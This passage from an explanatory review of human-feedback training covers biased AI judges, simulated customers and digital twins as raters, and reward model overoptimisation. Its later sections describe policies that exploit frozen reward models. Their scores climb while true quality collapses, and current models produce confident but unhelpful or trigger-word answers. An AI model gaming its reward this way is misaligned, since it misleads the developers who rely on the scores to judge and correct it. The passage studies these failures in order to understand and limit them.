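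*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often models and people preferred replies altered to be longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon over the original versions. The gap between reward models and people was more than 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure. Language models acting as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Models may overrate vague replies because such replies make fewer specific claims and so contain fewer obvious errors.

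The order of the replies can matter as much as their content. When Jha swapped the two replies, the three models reversed their verdicts on 24–45% of pairs. When one of the models answered with a single digit instead of a structured record, it gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Lambert's rule of thumb that language models are consistent but biased therefore holds only while the prompt and answer format stay the same. Developers can cancel much of the order effect by showing the model each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did.

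Other biases vary from model to model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the strength of style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and that length bias differed between model families. A correction tuned on one company's model may therefore fail on another's.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts an AI judge's probabilities after the judge has produced them. Suppose a judge gives replies from its own model family an 80% chance of winning, but people choose those replies only 60% of the time. The method moves the prediction towards 60%, and does the same for many overlapping groups of replies at once. It reduced the measured biases and improved predictions of human choices, but developers still need human votes to find out which predictions are wrong and by how much.

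### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people, both as customers and as raters. The comparison used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders. The agent was always GPT-5.2. People played the customer, following written instructions, and then filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations and a measure of how much people differ from one another.

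The overall likeness score runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares their ratings. Each measured habit receives a score of

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

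where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the human one. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores about 7 for this habit.

The best customer simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, compared with 92.7 between groups of people. Simulated customers were generally too polite and cooperative, and gave too much information at the start. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers, but up to 77.8% of the time with some simulators.

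The simulators' ratings were also too positive. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 closely because its accuracy as a rater was near the average, and compared its ratings with those of the people who had taken part in the same conversations. Its ratings of whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes") were 1.11 points too high, which is 55% of the scale. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale, but its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly too low. Training a policy on such ratings would do less to make it more pleasant to deal with, because the simulated customer's ratings are already high.

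More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 overall, while the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The simulators that were good at playing a customer were not always good at rating. Claude 3 Haiku gave the most accurate ratings of all 31 simulators, with an average error of about 22% of the scale, but its overall score was only 61.8. In a small test, instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person, by revealing information gradually and showing frustration, lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

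An automatic check used in place of a rater often disagreed with customers. τ-bench passes a conversation if the final state of the database is correct. Customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

The participants were role-playing, and most were English speakers in the United States. Someone who has really missed a flight might be less patient and rate the agent more harshly, which would make the true gap larger.

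### Newer simulators

*MIMESIS* repeats part of that experiment with newer, stronger models. It leaves out the ratings, because comparing them would have required new surveys of people. On the remaining five parts, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.3, compared with 91.75 between people. DeepSeek-V3.1's earlier results come to 76.4 on the same five parts, so the newer general-purpose models had barely improved. This comparison is rough, because the two papers name different service agents. Two much smaller models built as simulators, Osim-8B and MIMESIS-9B, scored higher, at 80.4 and 80.2. Training on human behaviour seems to help more than general ability, but these scores don't show whether the newer simulators still rate too generously.

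Simulated users can already pass for real ones in coding sessions. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. This tests what the simulated users wrote but not how they would rate the agent's work.

Google's ConvApparel dataset lets researchers study satisfaction more directly. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), it contains 4,146 conversations between people and AI shopping assistants, some deliberately bad, along with the shoppers' own reports of satisfaction and frustration. Google's researchers told one shopper simulator to quit if it became too annoyed, but it still behaved differently from real shoppers.

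## How accurately models predict particular people and groups

Developers can tell a simulated rater whom to imitate. To represent a population, they might ask a model 1,000 times which letter to a landlord is better, each time as a different person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio or a student in Texas. The answers could show where raters disagree, which a single average judgment would hide. A chatbot trained on them could learn that some tenants want a firm letter and others a polite one. This works only if each imitation resembles the people it stands for and the answers vary as much as real people's do.

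Most of the evidence comes from surveys and psychology experiments, where researchers can compare simulated answers with real ones. Few of these studies include ratings of AI output, so most provide only indirect evidence of how accurately models predict raters' judgments.

### Simulations built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best results. Its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, then answered the same questions again two weeks later.

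For each participant, the researchers put some of this material into the model's prompt and instructed it to answer as that person. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The prompt never contained the person's answer to the question being tested, and the researchers dropped questions that largely repeated the interview.

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the person's answer | Normalised accuracy |
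|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy allows for people's own inconsistency. It divides the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers:

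$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{72.8}{79.5} \approx 0.92$$

The measure behind this result is generous, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%. A stricter measure counts only the improvement over that answer. On this measure, the most detailed simulation scores 67%, covering 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the most common answer and people's own consistency, while the simulation based on demographics scores 5%. Scores above 100% are possible, because a perfect predictor could beat a person's own second attempt, just as it can beat a second rater.

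Telling the model someone's age, race and politics made its predictions hardly more accurate than telling it nothing about the person. This matters because a short demographic description is a common and easy way to set up a simulated person. The interviews helped because they contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about another four in ten. Someone who mentions studying full time, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews might do nearly as well, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

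The extra detail did not improve predictions in the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by an average of 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when money is at stake.

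### Centaur

Developers can also train the model itself on human behaviour. Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a model of human choices. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), Centaur is Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained further on about 10 million responses from 160 experiments. Its developers claim it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

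Training on human answers can help. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of Opus 5.5. But the claim about Centaur is much broader, because it covers experiments that nobody has run yet, which have no human answers to train on.

### Opinion polls and demographic groups

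Like developers who want a simulated panel, pollsters need to know how accurately models predict people's answers, and they can check this against good data. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes a test in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins from profile information and compared their answers with high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) shows that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

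A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the overall figure right. Suppose 60% of younger tenants and 40% of older ones prefer a firm letter to a polite one, and the two groups are equally large. A simulation that predicts 95% and 5% would still get the overall figure of 50% right. A chatbot trained on it would write firm letters for younger tenants and polite ones for older tenants, and two in five tenants would get the kind they don't prefer.

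The survey company Verasight has published figures for errors of this kind. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its findings are consistent with Pew's. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an early test in which language models' estimates of public approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress were off by 4 to 23 percentage points. Errors for the main demographic groups averaged about 8 points and reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never gave that answer.

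Richer data can reduce the differences in accuracy between groups. In the interview study, simulations based on demographics were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst. For simulations based on interviews and surveys, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers.

### Digital twins on new questions

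The interview study tested twins mostly on standard survey questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested them on newer questions. It began with about 2,000 people who had already answered more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic choices. An earlier test of these people's twins had reported a normalised accuracy of 88%. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They registered the outcomes and main measures in advance, so they could not select favourable ones afterwards.

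Accuracy here depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
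| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Full twins, built from more than 500 of a person's answers, were only 0.002 more accurate than twins built from demographics alone, a difference that is not statistically significant. They did have a higher correlation, which measures how well the twins sort people from low to high. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, and full twins answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. The full twins' correlation of about 0.2 is still weak, comparable to that between height and intelligence.

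These results come from GPT-4.1, which is now old. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and twins built on Centaur did worse. The difference from the interview study is probably due more to the questions than to the model. Park and colleagues' twins could draw on a person's other answers to the same survey, whereas a question about a hiring algorithm has little to do with a personality test taken months earlier.

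One of the five distortions Peng and colleagues describe is that the twins' answers stayed too close to the answers the model would give with no information about anyone. Another is stereotyping. On a seven-point scale, a twin's answer differed by an average of 1.5 points from the answer of the person it represented, but by only 0.8 from that of a twin built from demographics alone. A third is uneven accuracy, which was higher for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate.

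The remaining two distortions concern the content of the answers. The twins' answers showed ideological biases, including a more favourable view of technology. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than people were and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. When they rated the creativity of ideas, they gave lower scores to those labelled as human. Their answers were also too rational and tended to reflect facts that their humans did not know.

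The bias towards technology is the most worrying of these for developers who want ratings of AI output, because a twin with that bias may rate a chatbot too highly. Twins' answers also tracked people's answers less closely on questions that, like ratings, called for a positive or negative evaluation.

### Why a larger panel does not help

A pollster can reduce chance error by asking more people, but simulated people share a model and therefore many of its errors. When Verasight tested a digital-twin system in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns), increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

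Peng and colleagues found that their twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. They calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten real people, so a panel of a thousand twins is about as informative as ten people on such questions.

Consistent results can hide how poorly a model predicts people's answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from a research network's blog, describes a survey about plant-based meat that researchers repeated in three weekly waves. The best simulation method reproduced its own results 86% of the time, compared with 87% for human samples. But nearly all the simulated samples scored below 0.50 on the study's measure of agreement with people.

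### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A language model may match people's answers to a well-known question because it has read about the question and how people answered it. Schröder and colleagues tested whether models still match people's answers when the wording changes. They took 30 moral scenarios from published research and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical. Centaur, the Llama model it is based on, and two OpenAI models rated both versions.

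| Scenario, with the altered version | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (rightfully) convicted prisoners | 2.6 (−1.35) | 3.86 (3.81) |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame (shave) him | −2.94 (0.48) | −3.9 (−3.82) |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats (rats) | −2.78 (1.24) | −3.96 (−1.59) |

On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Centaur scored 0.61, slightly below the Llama model its developers built it from, so training on 10 million human responses didn't help here.

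The original correlations are also less impressive than they look, because people rated every original scenario as clearly good or clearly bad. A program that gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would correlate with people's average ratings at about 0.99. The altered scenarios were harder partly because many fall in the middle of the scale, where a model has to predict how good or bad people consider an act. All four models are old, and current ones would probably handle the word "rightfully" correctly. Still, the experiment shows that a near-perfect correlation on familiar cases can reveal little about how well a model will predict ratings of new ones.

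Newer tests suggest that predictions are still more accurate for familiar questions and experiments. Morris and colleagues report that the digital-twin system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, both of which pollsters ask about constantly. Its error reached 12.8 points on questions that were more recent or had attracted less attention. Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which the model's training data probably described, but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one.

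Upcoming elections test models on results that can't be in their training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that across 14 races, simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (as a root mean square, which gives large misses more weight), while averages of real polls missed by 6.4. The simulation was less than two points worse, but Senate races are a familiar kind of question even when the result is unknown.

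Developers most need predictions for unfamiliar cases, because training leads the policy to write replies that nobody has rated. Testing a simulated panel on well-known survey questions will therefore tend to overstate how useful it would be. A more informative test would compare the panel's ratings of the policy's latest replies with those of a few hundred people.

### The right average with the wrong spread

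A simulated panel can match people's average rating of every reply and still misrepresent their preferences. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play different people and rate each person's feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a national survey, but the distribution of ratings was not. Simulated answers also varied too little for 154 of the 164 outcomes in Peng and colleagues' studies. In the interview study, simulations based on demographics had 70% of the human standard deviation, and those based on interviews and surveys had 87%.

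Suppose ten tenants and ten simulated tenants rate two letters from 0 to 10:

| Panel | Number of raters | Firm letter | Polite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Real | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Simulated | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Simulated | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The real and simulated tenants both give the firm letter an average rating of 6 and the polite one 5.2. But 60% of the real tenants prefer the firm letter, compared with 90% of the simulated ones. The simulated tenants' ratings hardly vary from one tenant to another, so a small difference in averages is enough for nearly all of them to prefer the same letter.

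A reward model fitted to comparisons learns from these percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20$$

The simulated panel makes the gap more than five times too large, and training magnifies the error. With the KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies its starting odds of writing a firm letter by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the policy starts at 50% and $\beta$ is 0.5, it ends up writing firm letters 69% of the time with the real tenants' reward model and 99% with the simulated one. With a much weaker penalty, both would come close to 100%, because ordinary training also favours the majority. The simulated ratings also don't show how badly the firm letter serves some people. Four real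 tenants gave it a 3, but no simulated tenant rated it below 6.

AlpacaFarm added random noise to its simulated choices, which can correct the overall percentage but not the individual preferences. Reversing 37.5% of the simulated choices would bring 90% down to 60%, but the reversals would fall on tenants at random, so a chatbot still couldn't learn who wants a polite letter. The noise would also create disagreement where there is none. If every tenant rejected a letter that cites an invented law, the noisy panel would reject it only 62.5% of the time.

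Part of the narrowness may come from the training that makes chatbots useful. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that a large study found this training makes language models worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation. In a related finding, Park and colleagues saw little narrowing in the older GPT-4o's demographic simulations but a lot in Opus 5.5's.

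For some purposes, developers can ask a model directly what share of tenants would prefer the firm letter instead of simulating individual tenants. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a comparison with 996 real people. In that comparison, simulating individuals from demographic descriptions tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall result. A direct estimate can give a reward model a more realistic percentage, but it doesn't identify which tenants are in the minority.

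Training a model on other people's answers preserves individual differences better than giving a model interviews and surveys. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including answers that vary too little and exaggerated links between people's attitudes and their ideology. Compared with simulating people from their demographics, giving Opus 5.5 interviews and surveys reduced these distortions by a median of 53.5%, and the trained Qwen model reduced them by 69%. To train such a model to rate chatbot replies, developers would need real people's ratings of similar replies and enough information about each rater to explain why their ratings differ.

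## What happens when training optimises against a fixed reward model

A reward model that accurately predicts people's choices between ordinary replies can still be a poor target for training, because optimising for high scores also finds replies that the reward model overrates. More optimisation finds more of these replies, and a fixed reward model is not updated with new human judgements that could correct its errors.

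### How selection favours errors

Best-of-n sampling shows the problem without any training. The policy writes $n$ replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the replies are letters to a landlord, and each letter's score is its true value plus an error:

$$\hat{x} = x + z$$

True values and errors both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have nothing to do with quality. This reward model picks the better of two random letters 75% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of several real ones. On average, the winning letter looks like this:

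| Letters to choose from | Predicted score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Over all letters the errors cancel out, but the reward model overrates the best of 100 by 1.77 points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is

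$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(z)}$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of any winning score is error. The winner out of 1,000 is still better than the winner out of 100. With errors of this kind, searching more candidates always improves the winner, though by less than its score rises.

A harder search does damage when the reward model gives its highest scores to rare, bad replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies:

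| Reply | How often the policy writes it | True acceptability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reply C has an irrelevant feature that the reward model counts in its favour. If a tester draws pairs of different replies from this policy, the reward model ranks 92% of them correctly, because C seldom appears. Best-of-n sampling brings it up more and more often:

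| Replies to choose from | Average predicted score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four replies to choose from, selection mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. With 19 or more, the result is worse than taking the first reply, even though the predicted score keeps rising. This decline can't be predicted from the 92% accuracy.

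### A finished reward model and a new player

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern. The researchers trained programs to play nine Atari games, using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. New comparisons kept arriving while each program learned. The researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new program against it from scratch.

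The new program did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving good guidance from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted score in these three games climbed while its real score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprint the result in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They think better reward models could solve the problem in principle, but call the question of whether this will work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

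Careless raters are an unlikely cause, because a synthetic oracle with access to the real game score answered the comparisons in most of these experiments. The original programs also had periods when the predicted score rose while the real score fell, but they recovered as new comparisons came in. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

### Success with one policy and failure with the next

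*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied why a reward model that works for its original policy can fail for a new one. One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run. In every run, the reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, while the policy trained alongside it practised for between one million and eight million steps. All the reward models worked well for these original policies. The researchers then froze each reward model and trained five new policies on it, which gave 50 new policies for each amount of practice.

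More practice improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-practised policy soon runs well almost all the time, so nearly all the comparisons are between good clips. The reward model would then learn little about the clumsy movements that a new policy has to start with. This effect did not appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

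Another grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. It has an inside and an outside half, joined by a narrow gap, and the policy earns points for staying inside. The original policies stayed inside, so the reward models were trained on few examples from the outside half, and some models gave spuriously high scores to places there. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, scoring near zero.

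The tasks were simple and a synthetic oracle supplied the labels, but the result is still relevant to the common practice of downloading a public reward model and training a new policy against it. That reward model also learned from other policies' outputs. The risk is probably smaller for a chatbot than for the robot, because the chatbot can already write competently when this training starts, whereas the robot started with random movements.

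A reward model that passes this test can still fail later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected reward functions in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and the policies were near-optimal in all three. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when the new policy was trained for much longer than the original. The paper recommends stopping after the same number of steps as the original policy.

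### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the policy's real quality fell. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

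Two formulas fitted the large model's scores, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement over the starting policy, and the distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Both constants depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

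Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. (These values are invented for the example.) The slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, which reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b} = 2$$

At this peak the improvement is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$, and the KL divergence is $2^2 = 4$. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 148 replies. With 22,000 replies, $d$ is 3 and the improvement falls to 0.75. The whole improvement is lost at 24 million replies. In reinforcement learning the peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the improvement is gone once $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

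Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 replies, and it still predicted the scores when they tried 60,000.

The curves are averages, and results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten replies, a very small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it gave the top score to a sentence about a tornado, almost four times the sponge's score, although the large model scored that sentence much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, the small model's top-scoring reply was a pothole, which the large model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

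The same pattern appears in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on stored comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods. The formula predicted win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

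Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its judgements as the truth, even when they were mistaken. They say that their study therefore misses any gap between what raters choose and what they really want. But the pattern does not depend on this substitution, since AlpacaFarm reports the same rise and fall with real raters.

### The effect of size and data

Larger reward models postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, as the reward model grew, $a$ hardly changed but $b$ shrank steadily, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. In the best-of-n example, reducing $b$ from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the peak from a distance of 2 to 2.5 and raise it from 1 to 1.25. A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. A policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers tried only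 these two sizes.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

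$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

This formula implies that collecting more data of the same kind helps only slightly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the cost by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with $\log M$, so the same increase in data justifies only about twice the divergence.

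Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simplified model and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the human and much smaller ones as predictors. The formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in peak improvement, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest predictor, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. They selected among stored replies and did not train a policy on them.

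More data has a much larger effect if it comes from the current policy. Assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with new labels and a new reward model in each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final score. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated rounds of human feedback.

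### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers who cannot collect new labels usually try to limit the damage with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues left it out of their main experiments and tested it separately. At any given KL divergence, the policy's real quality was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

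If the result holds generally, a penalty can keep a policy near its peak quality but cannot raise that peak. The developer also has to locate the peak, which the reward model's predicted score doesn't show. Locating it requires human judgements of the trained policy's replies, or at least a better judge than the reward model.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. Suppose the starting policy thanks the user twice in 1 out of 100 replies, and the reward model gives those replies high scores. A policy that does so every time, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, from the starting policy. Picking the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of about 5.9. A penalty loose enough to allow useful improvement can therefore also allow a bad habit to appear in every reply.

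### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines separately trained reward models, usually by averaging their scores. In the grid world with two halves, McKinney and colleagues replaced the single reward model with an average of five, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The five models had different errors in the outside half, so few places there still had a high score after averaging.

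In the letters example, averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors would reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.2. The true value of the highest-scoring letter out of 100 would rise from 1.77 to 2.29, close to the 2.51 that a perfect judge would achieve. But if all five models made the same errors, the average would be no better than a single model. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons are likely to share some errors. For example, if longer answers nearly always won in those comparisons, all five will overrate length.

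The evidence on language models fits this reasoning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which ensembles improved the trained policy. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Reweighting old comparisons

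Ackermann and colleagues try to keep the reward model accurate for the current policy without collecting any new labels. At intervals during training, they refit the reward model to the old comparisons but change how much each one counts. A comparison between replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)}$$

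where each $\pi$ is the probability that the current or starting policy writes that reply. Comparisons between replies that have become more likely count for more.

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's letters were long, and training has raised this to 60%. For 1,000 old comparisons, the weights would be:

| Letters in the pair | Old comparisons | Weight of each | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
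| Both long | 10 | 36 | 36% |
| One long, one short | 180 | 2.67 | 48% |
| Both short | 810 | 0.20 | 16% |

The shares in the last column match those among pairs that the current policy would write. A small reward model cannot fit every kind of letter equally well, and the new weights focus its training on the kinds that the policy now writes.

The table also shows the weakness of the method. Ten comparisons now carry 36% of the weight, so one careless answer among them does as much harm as 36 such answers did on average before. For outputs that the starting policy almost never produced, there may be no human judgements to reweight. If it wrote a letter in verse once in a million times, the 2,000 letters in this dataset would have a 0.2% chance of including one. In theory, an unlimited dataset would remove this limit, because a language model gives every possible reply a probability above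 zero and the dataset would therefore contain them all.

To avoid relying on a few comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights heavily in their language model experiments, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001. That turns a weight of 36 into 1.004 and a weight of a million into 1.014. This leaves a slight tilt towards the current policy's replies but removes most of the theoretical correction.

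The method still did better than ordinary training. A larger reward model again stood in for the human and compared the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts with reference summaries. The smallest policy, trained three times from different starting points, won 73.6% of comparisons, up from 62.9% with ordinary training. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains for chatbots were only about three percentage points.

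Much of the improvement came from resetting the KL penalty each time the team refitted the reward model, so that it measured distance from the current policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, training with only the reset penalty won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so the reset alone gave about two thirds of the gain. The remaining four points could partly be due to chance, since the results of ordinary training varied by almost three points between runs.

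### Overoptimisation with current reward models

Policies still exploit current reward models, even though these are much larger than those in the early experiments and many reason in writing before they judge. In slides for an RLHF course, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Typical exploits are long, confident but unhelpful answers, and rare words that happen to trigger a high score.

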